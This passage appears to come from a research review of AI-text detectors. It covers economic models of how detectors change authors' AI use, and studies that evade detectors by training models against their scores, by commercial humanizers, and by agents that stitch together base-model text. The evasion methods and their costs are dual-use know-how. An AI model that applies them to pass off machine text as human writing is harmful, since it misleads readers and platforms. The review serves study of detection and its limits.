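The 2026 model by Jagadeesan and colleagues adds this choice. As before, the detector flags a text when its first coordinate, *z*₁, exceeds a threshold ν, while quality depends on all the coordinates. The author first decides what share of the work, α, to give to the AI. The draft is a weighted average of what the author would write alone and what the AI would write alone. The author can then edit the draft, and chooses α and the final text *z* to maximise

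*Q*(*z*) − β · 1[*z*₁ > ν] − γ(1 − α) − *C*(draft, *z*).

*Q* is the quality of the final text, and β is the penalty if the detector flags that text. γ is the extra cost of writing everything by hand, and *C* is the cost of editing. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the cost of an edit always exceeds the quality it adds, so authors edit only to avoid detection.

They prove that introducing a detector can make some authors use AI more. In a small example, the detected trait is a flaw such as stock phrases, and each unit of it lowers quality by 1. The author's own text has 1 unit and the AI's text has 3, but the AI's text is 0.2 better in other respects. Measured in the same units as quality, writing by hand takes 1.5 more effort than using AI, and removing the trait completely takes 1.6 for the handwritten text and 3.2 for the AI text. The detector flags text with any of the trait, and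 the penalty is 5.

| | Unedited, no detector | Unedited, with the penalty | Edited to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 | −7.5 | −1.5 − 1.6 = −3.1 |
| AI-written | −3 + 0.2 = −2.8 | −7.8 | 0.2 − 3.2 = −3.0 |

Without a detector, the author writes by hand, because −2.5 is better than −2.8. With the detector, the best choice is to have the AI write the post and then edit it. Splitting the work doesn't help as long as each further unit of the trait is no harder to remove than the one before.

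The AI saves the author 1.5 and adds 0.2 in quality, a total advantage of 1.7. Without a detector, the two extra units of stock phrases in the AI text outweigh this advantage because they lower quality by 2. With the detector, the author has to clean up either text, and removing the two extra units offsets only 1.6 of the advantage, so using the AI becomes the better choice.

A harsher penalty doesn't solve the problem. This author writes by hand and accepts the flag if the penalty is below 0.5, but switches to edited AI text at any penalty above that.

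Readers benefit in this example because the quality of the post rises from −1 to 0.2, but the author is worse off by 0.5. The platform has succeeded if it wants better posts. If it wants posts written by people, it has instead turned a human writer into an AI user, and its detector passes the result.

### When a detector can't increase AI use

Jagadeesan and colleagues identify three cases in which no author will use AI more because of a detector:

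- *Editing is impossible.* The only way to reduce the detected trait is then to give the AI less of the work.
- *The detected trait improves quality.* If the detector looks for polish, for example, an author who edits the AI's text to pass loses some of what made it attractive.
- *The cost of editing follows a certain pattern.* This includes costs that are strictly proportional to the amount of the trait removed.

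The third case would rule out the example above, in which the first unit costs 1.6 to remove and the next two cost 0.8 each. In the third case, an edit has to cost more than it adds in quality, so if every unit cost the same to remove, each would cost more than 1. Removing the AI's two extra units would then cost more than 2, and the detector would make AI text less attractive.

Real editing probably does cost less per unit as the amount grows. Humanizers charge by the word, regardless of how many telltale phrases a text contains, and telling a chatbot to avoid a phrase takes the same effort whether it would have appeared twice or twenty times. But very low editing costs don't fit the model either. If cleaning up the AI's text cost only 1, the author would do it to improve quality and would use AI even without a detector, so the detector would not affect that choice.

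The increase also depends on false positives. In the model, authors change nothing if the text they would have posted anyway already passes. If the threshold in the example were 1 instead of 0, the handwritten post would pass and the author would keep writing by hand. So a detector can only push people who write entirely by hand into using AI if it flags their handwritten posts.

This should be rare with a detector that has as few false positives as Pangram had on abstracts. It is more plausible with LinkedIn's classifier, which targets generic posts regardless of who wrote them. People who already use AI for part of a post may also be pushed to use more, because a detector may flag their mixed text.

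### A detector can make posts worse

A detector that reduces AI use can still lower quality. Suppose the AI's text in the example is now 2.5 better in other respects, perhaps because its arguments are more interesting. The threshold is 1, so handwritten text passes, and removing each unit of the trait lowers the author's payoff by 2.5.

Without a detector, the author uses the AI and gets −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, compared with −2.5 for writing by hand. With a detector and a penalty of 5, posting the AI's text unedited gives −5.5, and editing the bad trait down to 1 gives −1 + 2.5 − 5 = −3.5. The author therefore writes by hand. This removes two units of the bad trait, but readers also lose the better arguments, and the quality of the post falls from −0.5 to −1.

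If the detected trait is a good one, such as polish, the harm is more direct, because removing it makes the text worse.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, a detector improves quality for some authors and makes no difference for others. These results show only that such authors can exist. To work out how common each kind is, a platform would need to know how much effort editing and writing take its authors, and how much AI improves or worsens their posts.

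The effect on the detected trait is much more predictable. In the model, for every author, access to AI never lowers the trait and a detector never raises it. Jagadeesan and colleagues find a similar rise and fall in the use of certain words in computer science abstracts. A platform that judges its penalty by detector scores will therefore tend to conclude that the penalty works. In the first example, the score falls from 1 to 0 even though the author has gone from using no AI to using it for the whole post.

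### What if editing costs differ?

The model assumes that an edit takes the same effort in handwritten and AI text, and the result of the first example depends on this. If cleaning up handwritten text took 1.4 units of effort instead of 1.6, writing by hand would come to −2.9, which is better than the −3.0 for using AI.

In practice, either people who write their own text or people who use a chatbot could find it easier to avoid the traits a detector penalizes. People know their own writing and can rephrase it easily, but they may not notice which of their habits look machine-like. An author who uses a chatbot can ask it to avoid a trait from the start, perhaps in one sentence. If that is easier than rephrasing one's own writing, a detector would make AI text more attractive.

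Authors in the model also decide only once, the detector never changes, and an author's rewards don't depend on what anyone else posts. Retraining the detector would make editing take more work if authors had to keep finding new ways to evade it. Competition for places in a feed can change what an author gains from quality.

### What if authors don't know the threshold?

The least realistic assumption is that authors know the threshold exactly. It is standard in this field, but Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic in 2005. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) make a similar criticism of most work since Dalvi's. They argue that both sides in a security contest try to hide what they know, and that the defender should instead assign probabilities to what an attacker might do.

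Applying this idea to authors changes the first example. Suppose the author is sure that an edited post will pass, but unsure whether the detector will flag an unedited handwritten one. A 10% chance of losing 5 is an average loss of 0.5, which equals the gap between −2.5 and −3.0. An author who thinks the risk is below 10% keeps writing by hand, so the detector doesn't increase AI use, even though it will flag the post.

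Authors can also overestimate the risk of a false positive. Suppose the real threshold is 1.5, so the detector would never flag what this author writes by hand. If the author fears a 20% chance of a flag, writing by hand is worth −3.5 on average and edited AI text looks better, so the author switches to AI to avoid a penalty that would never have come. Uncertainty therefore keeps authors who underestimate false positives from switching to AI, but leads some who overestimate them to switch.

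### Does secrecy help the platform?

Platforms have an obvious reason to keep their rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when people have to guess the rule. They define the "price of opacity" as the rule-maker's error when people respond to their guess, minus its error when people know the rule.

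Keeping the threshold secret can cause many false positives even if authors guess it closely, because those who edit their posts usually do just enough to pass. In the earlier example, handwritten posts scored up to 50 and the detector flagged everything above 40. Suppose authors think the threshold is 43. People whose handwritten posts score between 43 and 50 edit them down to 43, and people between 40 and 43 leave theirs alone. The detector flags them all, so a guess that was off by 3 points affects everyone in a 10-point range. The machine-written posts still fail, so in this case secrecy only adds false positives.

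Secrecy can also help a platform when the people who guess wrong are the ones it wants to stop. But in an experiment with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. A newcomer to a social network who writes without AI also has few examples, while an agency with 50 accounts can compare results across all of them.

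Frequently changing a secret rule doesn't necessarily help the rule-maker. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, the rule-maker makes several times as many mistakes as it would by publishing each rule.

A platform could also reveal part of its rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method of releasing information gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass but others don't learn enough to game the system. This method might help authors who are wrongly flagged, but it would be hard to use against AI text if the same advice, such as avoiding a certain phrase, helps chatbot users just as much.

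Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, measured how long the advantage of keeping a classifier secret lasts. They hid a fixed classifier from simulated people who pooled reports of its decisions, with 5% of the reports wrong. Secrecy often helped at first, but on card fraud data the advantage was gone within 100 reports. It should last longer on a platform that demotes posts silently, because one post's view count is much weaker evidence of the detector's decision than a report that is right 95% of the time. Authors also lack the list of candidate classifiers that the simulated people started with.

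Geary and Gouk propose choosing at random between two classifiers for each decision. The platform can announce this, because authors still won't know which classifier it will use on a particular post. Suppose passing is worth $4 to an author, and disguising a post costs $3 for either classifier or $6 for both. Against a single known classifier, the author pays $3 to gain $4. If the platform chooses between the two at random, a $3 disguise is worth only $2 because it works half the time, and the $6 disguise is worth $4, so the author would lose money on either.

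In tests on credit, card fraud and housing data, the random mixture was up to 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single classifier, but only when gaming was moderately hard. When gaming was very easy, both approaches did no better than chance. A platform would be in that position if a one-cent humanizer could get past both detectors. Randomising could still help if disguising a post from one detector made the other more likely to flag it, but the platform would then sometimes treat identical posts differently.

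## How well does text optimised against a detector evade it, and what does it lose?

The theory assumes a value for what a text loses when it is disguised. To measure that loss, researchers have trained language models to evade detectors and run text through commercial humanizers, then checked how the writing changed.

Detectors can do very well on text that nobody has tried to disguise. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which eleven teams had to tell New York Times articles from imitations by six language models. The winning team scored a perfect 1.0, and four others scored above 0.99. But the teams could train on the same newspaper and the same six models, which made their task much easier than a platform's.

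Even ordinary rewriting makes detectors somewhat less accurate. *ARB* (2026) cites a test of detectors that were almost perfect on ChatGPT's answers. They lost 12 to 13 percentage points on translations, summaries and paraphrases of the same answers, although nobody had designed these to fool a detector.

### Training a model on a detector's score

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to evade a detector. They had the model write two continuations of the opening words of a web page. They then used the detector to pick the one that looked more human and trained the model to write more like it, so nobody had to write or judge any text by hand.

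Training a language model for less than a day to evade a detector from OpenAI cut the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. About 10,000 queries to a detector were enough for a clear effect, and that many queries to a commercial detector typically cost less than $150.

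Training raised the model's perplexity on human-written web pages, a check for damage to the model, only from 8.7 to 9.0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A value of 8.7 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 8.7 equally likely words.

Stronger evasion reduced text quality more. When Nicks and colleagues let the model drift further from its original state, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.28, meaning it usually scored human text as more machine-like than the model's. Perplexity rose to 11.7, and GPT-4 judged the trained model's text more fluent than the original model's in only 41% of comparisons. Under an equally weak limit on drift, a model trained against the commercial detector GPTZero wrote nonsense about British battalions that "fell foul of Zener Cards".

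Nicks and colleagues also tried the attack on creative writing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the commercial detector Originality caught 89% of a small chat model's stories before training, 32% after one round of training and 23% after a second. They concluded that people should stop relying on detectors. That was reasonable for the detectors of the time, but companies have since replaced most of them.

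### Why simpler writing is a cheap solution

Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, describe an entry to a contest in which teams try to get machine-written text past detectors they can't see. They built a stand-in detector from the previous year's data and trained a small Llama model against it. If *D*(*y*) is the probability the stand-in gives that text *y* is machine-written, the reward is

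*r*(*y*) = 1 − *D*(*y*).

The model writes a group of texts, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the detector gives three drafts probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 of being machine-written, and the reward is one minus that probability. The detector would still flag the third draft, but its reward of 0.40 is well above the others' 0.05 and 0.10, so training makes the features that set it apart more likely. If that draft happened to use plainer words, the next drafts will too.

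Before training, 1 of the model's 66 texts passed the stand-in. After training, 65 passed when the program could make up to ten attempts at each text and keep one that passed, and 39 passed with a single attempt.

The texts had become shorter and more repetitive:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 551 words | 374 words |
| Different words, as a share of all words | 48% | 41% |
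| Repeated three-word sequences | 4% | 11% |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 42 | 53 |

Shorter texts normally repeat fewer words, so the drop in word variety is larger than it looks. The average sentence did not get shorter, so the texts became easier to read because they used easier words.

The reward doesn't measure whether text is interesting, accurate or varied, so the model loses no reward by giving these up. Simplification is also easy to find by trial and error, because making a draft slightly plainer can earn a slightly better score, and training can repeat that step many times. A convincing human voice needs many features that fit together, such as consistent opinions, habits and odd word choices. A model is unlikely to produce all of them by chance, and one alone may not improve the score.

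Repetition was a side effect, not how the model evaded detection. A second version, which had to stay closer to the original, repeated itself even more, but only 53 of its 66 texts evaded the detector. Without any such constraint, the model ended up repeating the same word fragments.

### Making the meaning survive

A model can also evade a detector by changing what the text says. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore treat meaning as a separate limit. Their model rewrites a text *x* as *y*, and training looks for the rewriting that

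maximises the average of 1 − *D*(*y*), while keeping the average of *S*(*x*, *y*) at 0.85 or more.

*S* is BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context and gives 1 for a perfect match. If the average similarity drops below 0.85, the program gives similarity more weight in the next round of training, and if the average is above 0.85, it gives evasion more weight.

| | Texts that pass the detector | Similarity to the original |
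|---|---|---|
| Original AI text | 0.7% | – |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 3.0% | 0.854 |
| Trained only to evade | 89.5% | 0.798 |
| Trained to evade within the limit | 72.5% | 0.857 |

With the limit in place, the share of rewrites that passed fell by 17 percentage points, but most still passed. This is evidence that evasion doesn't require a large change in meaning, at least against the open research detector that Wang and colleagues trained on. However, the limit applies to the average, so a few rewrites can be badly distorted if many others are faithful. BERTScore can also stay high when a rewrite changes one date, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a complete test of meaning.

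Another approach leaves the model alone and changes how each word is chosen. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program then draws one. *EASE* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes the draw more random, especially where the model is most confident. Across five detectors with a false positive rate of 1%, the average detection rate fell from 65.5% to 33.9%. The perplexity of the text, as measured by the model that wrote it, rose from 4.2 to 7.8.

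Many free detectors flag text that a language model can predict too easily, so making the text less predictable helps it pass. Higher perplexity doesn't have to mean worse writing, since human writing is also less predictable than a language model's. But an unlikely word can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked quality mainly by counting words shared with the original Wikipedia passage, which doesn't show whether a new sentence is true.

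### Does evasion carry over to another detector?

An author who wants to pass LinkedIn's classifier has to practise on a different detector. Nicks and colleagues found that this sometimes works. Training a language model to evade OpenAI's detector cut Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, perhaps because the two detectors have similar designs. The training had no effect on DetectGPT, which works differently.

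Training against a weak detector helped least. When the model trained against Winston, a commercial detector, Winston's AUROC fell from 0.53 to 0.20, but the median AUROC across five detectors rose from 0.75 to 0.78. The model had probably learned to exploit a quirk specific to Winston. A detector that is hard to fool is more likely to rely on features that other good detectors also use.

Wang and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the detector used in training. They tested two of their models on the same collection of texts:

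| Trained against | Texts that pass MAGE | Texts that pass RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 86% | 65% |
| RADAR | 19% | 95% |

MAGE and RADAR are free research detectors, and commercial detectors seem harder to evade this way. Tommasel and Rodriguez's two entries came only sixth and seventh against the contest's unseen detectors. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested a rewriting model that other researchers had trained against open-source detectors, and found that it did not usefully evade GPTZero or Pangram.

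Direct access to a strong detector doesn't guarantee evasion either. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) let Claude Opus 5 check its drafts against Pangram up to 15 times per text. The average share of text labelled as AI fell only from 77% to 75%, and quality fell too. Telling Claude to avoid the usual signs of AI prose didn't help. In the spam experiments, feedback made filters easy to evade because a spammer could test one word at a time. Pangram's score seems to depend on features that a model can't easily change by revising its own draft, though 15 checks are very few compared with the thousands that Nicks and colleagues used.

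Training a model on human style can make its text harder to detect, even without any feedback. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained models this way, and detectors lost between 5 and 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share of machine-written texts that the detector MAGE caught fell from 99% to less than 20%.

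### A detector that compares styles

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) responds to Nicks and colleagues' conclusion that detection may be hopeless. Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated the attack with Reddit comments and added a detector that compares a text's style with 100 examples from the original model. Training the model against Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, cut that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but the style detector's AUROC only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. It was also 0.96 when the model was trained against the style detector itself.

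They argue that a generic "human" score gives a model no particular person to imitate, so the model never arrives at a real human style. They then built a program that rewrites text in one author's style, using 16 of that author's texts as examples. It turned a tidy comment about a television series into one that began "Lol yea it was killing me I was so pumped". Rewrites like this got past every detector they tried, including the style detector when it had only one text to judge.

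When Rivera Soto and colleagues pooled many texts optimised to evade detection, the detectors could again distinguish them from human writing. A platform holds everything an account has posted, so it could judge fifty posts together, while a commercial detector is usually given only the one text a customer pastes in. But the style detector also had examples from the model that generated the texts, and a platform won't always know which model an author used.

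### What commercial humanizers do to a text

Most people who want to disguise a post will use a humanizer instead of training a model. *Humanized but Still True?* analysed the October 2026 results of a public benchmark that runs 33 AI-written texts through 11 commercial humanizers and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. Evasion varied widely between tools. The detectors gave WriteHuman's output an average 96% probability of being human, but only 13% for output from Undetectable AI, which offers refunds for flagged text.

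Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, such as lines for asking a manager for a promotion, and rewording those does little harm. But 10 of the tools altered at least one number or name in more than 20% of the texts.

Tools that evaded detection better did not reliably damage more facts. WriteHuman preserved facts poorly, but UndetectedGPT scored 87% on evasion and had one of the lowest rates of texts with altered facts. Undetectable AI was the worst at evading detection, yet it altered facts in 55% of the texts. With only 20 relevant texts per tool, the test could easily have missed a moderate trade-off. Still, the results suggest that much of the damage comes from careless rewriting and that a better tool could avoid it.

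Light rewriting may not help text evade detection. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small model made AI texts less formal and varied their sentence lengths, but the results were at least as easy for every detector to detect as the originals. The model had added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting moved many texts towards a score of about 0.5, where the detector is unsure, but not clearly into the human range. A platform would still demote such texts if its threshold were strict, but not if it were cautious.

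*DAMAGE*, a paper by three Pangram employees, sorts 19 humanizers and paraphrasers into three tiers by quality. When GPT-4o was asked whether the original AI text or the humanized version was more fluent, it chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best tools, 15% for the middle tier and 3% for the worst. The poor tools inserted invented citations and stray characters, while the better ones kept the tone of the original. An author who buys a bad humanizer may therefore get a post that passes the detector but puts off readers.

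### Do detectors recover after retraining?

In *DAMAGE*'s tests on student essays, at a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero caught 99.7% of ordinary AI text but only 60% of humanized text. Pangram's team then retrained their own detector on humanized examples, which made up less than 1% of the training texts, though the team repeated each one 18 times. The new detector also caught text from humanizers that were not in its training data.

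The team also ran human-written essays through humanizers and kept them labelled "human". The detector could then learn to ignore the traces of a humanizer and rely on what remained of the original text. If the team had labelled all humanized text as AI, the detector might have learned to flag anyone who used a humanizer on their own writing. Adding output from the worst humanizers raised false positives, so the team used only the best ones.

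Pangram's staff also trained a model against their own detector and report that the detector remained fairly robust. They chose both the tests and the attack, and the company benefits if customers believe its detector withstands them. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, who tested several detectors in 2025, provide more independent support. They found near-zero error rates for Pangram, including on humanized text, and weaker results for its rivals.

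Those results may not hold for newer models and humanizers. In Nakajima and Mizuno's more recent test, Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Dhingra and Pruthi provide a rare comparison of two versions of a commercial detector on the same evasive texts. Pangram 3.3.2 gave these texts an average AI score of 5%, and Pangram 4 gave them 24%. The newer version did much better against a method that Pangram doesn't claim to cover, but it still missed most of the text.

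Free detectors that nobody retrains do worse. *Humanized but Still True?* also tested two of them, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on passages by American government agencies and rewrites of those passages by 2026 models. The AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39, which means the detectors tended to rate the rewrites as more human than the originals. Jev, a general-purpose model that was asked who had produced each text, did much better on the full set of passages, but it wrongly labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

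### Text from base models

Developers train a base model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Further training to answer questions and follow instructions turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that commercial detectors mostly fail to recognise text from base models.

They gave two versions of Llama 3 the first sentence of human-written passages and had each version continue the text. The detectors gave these average probabilities that a person had written the result:

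| | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 97% | 99% |
| Assistant version | 30% | 17% |

The base model had no training in evasion. Xu and colleagues also trained assistant models further on ordinary web pages, again without using a detector, and the models' text regained much of its human appearance. The detectors therefore seem to measure habits that models acquire in assistant training, rather than machine origin in general. GPTZero and Pangram gave the researchers free credits for these tests.

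Pangram's developers deliberately left out base models because, according to *DAMAGE*, they write worse text and few people use them. This makes sense for a product that has to catch what people post, and Dhingra and Pruthi say that Pangram's technical report puts base-model text outside the detector's scope. Base-model text may still be detectable. Nicks and colleagues started with a base Llama-2 model, and Originality detected its text with an AUROC of 0.99, although GPTZero and Winston did little better than guessing.

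Base models continue a text instead of following instructions, so Xu and colleagues trained one to rewrite AI text and ran each passage through it up to ten times. With each round, the text looked more human but kept less of its meaning. In one example, a news story about police officers who built a "crime scene" sandcastle went from 0% to 100% human on both detectors. The rewrite also moved an incident from 2016 to November 2018, but the automatic judge still gave it 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning.

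In September, Dhingra and Pruthi tried to avoid this loss by having Claude Opus 5 do the thinking while a base model supplied the words. Claude asked the base model for many continuations, picked out usable fragments and joined them with a few words of its own. The researchers aimed for 90% of the final text to come from the base model or from material the user had provided.

| Task | Quality score | Share Pangram labels as AI | Cost per text |
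|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 1.00 → 0.89 | 100% → 6% | $0.06 → $1.70 |
| Answers based on a document | 0.82 → 0.88 | 13% → 3% | $0.11 → $0.98 |
| Following exact instructions | 0.96 → 0.94 | 97% → 23% | $0.08 → $1.01 |
| Health questions | 0.70 → 0.62 | 100% → 66% | $0.13 → $3.60 |

The first figure in each pair is for Claude writing alone. Evasion worked best for stories, where almost any fluent continuation can be useful. It worked worst for health questions, because Claude had instructions to put accuracy first and often couldn't find enough correct text among the base model's suggestions. A LinkedIn post about leadership is probably closer to a story, since few readers will check its claims.

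The costs don't include running the base model. Spending $1.70 would be worthwhile for the earlier example's post, which loses $4 to demotion, but far too much for a comment that earns one cent. Dhingra and Pruthi found that having Claude retype the fragments instead of copying them lowered the average cost from $1.82 to $1.37, with about the same quality and evasion. They urge detector companies to add base-model text to their training data. That may help detectors catch this kind of text, but base models learn to imitate human text, so it could be hard to catch their output without also flagging more human writing.

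### Who has the advantage?

Evaders have the advantage against fixed detectors that they can query thousands of times, and against free detectors that nobody updates. Commercial detectors are much harder to evade with ordinary prompts, light rewriting or models trained to evade a different detector. Text from base models is the clearest exception, but few authors will assemble posts from it by hand. If a company built this method into a cheap humanizer, customers could use it without knowing anything about base models.

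Training on a detector's score tends to make writing plainer and more repetitive, repeated paraphrasing changes facts, and poor humanizers produce clumsy sentences. Readers will notice clumsy sentences, and authors may fix them or switch tools. A wrong date in a smooth paragraph is much harder to notice, and the author can't find it by checking a detector score or view count. A penalty on machine-looking text therefore gives authors more reason to fix bad style than false details.

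## Has writing outside the laboratory changed under this pressure?

Experiments can show that people could disguise machine-written text, but not how many do. Scientific papers are a good place to look because they are public and dated, and decades of them predate ChatGPT. Researchers have reason to worry about readers who dislike AI prose, and some conferences now run detectors, so papers show how writers respond to suspicion in general, not only to detectors.

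### The rise and fall of "delve"

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that had become much more common in scientific writing since ChatGPT's release, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of all 1.29 million papers posted from 2018 to 2024 on arXiv, a site where scientists share their work. The listed words and "delve" began to decline in April 2024. Other words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "significant", kept rising, while "is" and "are", which it uses less, kept falling.

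The same thing happened in full papers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The 2024 peak was nearly as high in papers that never mentioned language models, so it didn't come from authors quoting chatbots. But "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years.

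Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so Jagadeesan and colleagues checked whether this pattern was unusual. They sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and divided the period from late 2014 onwards into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window they took the 100 words whose use had changed most from the first year to the second, and had a language model sort them into topic words, such as "metaverse", and style words, such as "notably". A word counted as rising and falling if its use rose to at least 1.5 times its starting level, ended at least 5% below its peak, and didn't change direction too often.

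An average of 26.4 style words rose and fell in 2022–25, compared with at most 0.6 in any earlier window. More style words were changing in the latest window, but that explains only a small part of the gap. About 48% of the style words rose and fell, compared with less than 4% in every earlier window. Topic words rose and fell about as often as in the busiest earlier window.

A 5% fall is small, and the highest of twelve quarters will often be high partly by luck, so results for single words are unreliable. In one sample, "underscores" fitted the pattern and "underscore" didn't. But luck would have affected the earlier windows too, and the contrast with them remained when Jagadeesan and colleagues required a 20% fall.

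### Did authors drop the words, or did the models?

"Delve" could have become rarer because authors used AI less, because they removed the word or told the chatbot to avoid it, or because newer models produced it less often. The first explanation seems unlikely. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, researchers ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to a group of cancer journals and found AI text in 23% of abstracts in 2024, compared with almost none before ChatGPT.

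Geng and Trotta think authors dropped words such as "intricate" because published lists had given those words a bad reputation. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, after the decline had begun. Geng and Trotta also point to how much attention each list received. When they wrote, the two papers that listed words such as "intricate" had 87 and 58 citations, while their own paper, which listed "significant", had 11.

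The timing is good evidence about how the decline began but weaker evidence about why it continued. It also rules out only one model. Authors could have switched to another company's model that spring or used an updated version of the same one.

Kosch and colleagues think instead that newer models stopped producing the words. They argue that authors trying to avoid the marked words would have dropped all of them, not just some. This argument is weak on its own, since Geng and Trotta explain the same unevenness by saying that authors avoid only the notorious words.

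But some well-known markers kept rising, including "underscore", which was on the same published list as "delve". The em dash is better known than either word, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that its use roughly tripled in the discussion sections of medRxiv preprints (medical papers posted before peer review). By the third quarter of 2025, 23.5% of these sections contained one. At CHI, dashes between words rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history, though this rise is based on a single year.

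Some less notorious words have since fallen too. Geng and Trotta's data ended in 2024, when "significant" and "additionally" were still rising. Jagadeesan and colleagues followed computer science abstracts until September 2025 and list both words among those that rose and fell. They also list "effectively", "enhance" and "capabilities", which came from the same little-cited paper. A bad reputation doesn't explain these declines well, although authors may have become suspicious of more words over time.

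Authors edit out some markers of AI text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised AI drafts to sound more like themselves, with no detector to evade. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts but seldom removed words associated with AI.

Switching models can have a much larger effect on em dash use. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, told twelve models to avoid formatting such as headings and bullet points, then counted em dashes. Meta's Llama models used none, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words. Anthropic's newer models now rarely use the dash, so a decline in next year's papers wouldn't show that authors are removing dashes.

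Jagadeesan and colleagues name newer models as a possible cause but make no causal claim. Most likely, authors started the decline in spring 2024, and newer models account for most of the decline after that. Little of this evidence points to detectors in particular. Readers' complaints could have influenced both the authors and the companies.

The best-known AI words, such as "delve", became rarer while less noticeable changes continued. Kosch and colleagues found that the average word in CHI papers grew from 5.4 letters in 2023 to 5.8 in 2026, after staying close to 5.2 for almost 40 years. The papers' score on a standard measure of reading ease fell more between 2025 and 2026 than it had from 1982 to 2020. AI isn't the only possible cause, because words began to get longer in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the conference dropped its page limits that year. But a reader who looks for "delve" will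 now miss most AI text, and so will anyone who estimates AI use with a word list from 2024.

### How could anyone tell the explanations apart?

New models reach every conference at about the same time, but conferences adopt detectors at different times, so researchers could compare conferences that adopt one with similar conferences that don't. Suppose "delve" appears in 60 of every 10,000 abstracts at two conferences, and one of them starts using a detector. A year later the rate is 20 there and 30 at the other. New models and the word's general reputation can explain the shared drop of 30, while the detector may explain the extra drop of 10. The comparison would need many conferences, partly because heavy AI users might submit elsewhere.

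Running a second detector that the conference doesn't use would help. Counting words wouldn't be enough, because authors don't know which features the conference's detector uses. If papers started to pass that detector while the second still flagged them, authors would probably be disguising AI text. If both flagged fewer papers, authors might be using less AI, or their disguise might work on both.

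Researchers could also use rewrites like those that Nakajima and Mizuno collected to measure how much the models themselves have changed. If "delve" has declined as much in newer models' rewrites as in real papers, the change in the models would be enough to explain nearly all of the decline in papers, without authors editing the word out.

Any comparison over time has to score all texts the same way. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of 969 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A detector gave 28.2% of them its maximum AI score when it scored each paper as a whole, but when it scored 100-word passages, the share with high-confidence AI text was 12.7%.

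Wang and colleagues reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scientific publishing. They conclude that researchers increasingly understand how people can evade detectors, but have little long-term evidence of how people adapt to a detector in actual use. Few studies follow the whole sequence of a conference introducing a defence, authors changing their behaviour and the conference responding.

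### What happened after real rules and warnings?

*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) compared journals with and without rules on AI and found similar growth in AI-assisted writing. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to say what the rules did without knowing when each journal adopted them and what the trend was before. Journals with more AI-assisted writing may also have been more likely to adopt rules. Many of these rules permit AI and only call for disclosure, which gives authors much less reason to disguise their text than a penalty would.

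The cancer journals banned AI in peer review in late 2023, and the number of reviewer comments that the detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter. The study's summary gives the drop as more than 50%, but it is 26%, and counts this small can easily differ by that much by chance. The number then began to rise again. If the fall was real, it could mean that reviewers briefly stopped using AI or briefly hid it better.

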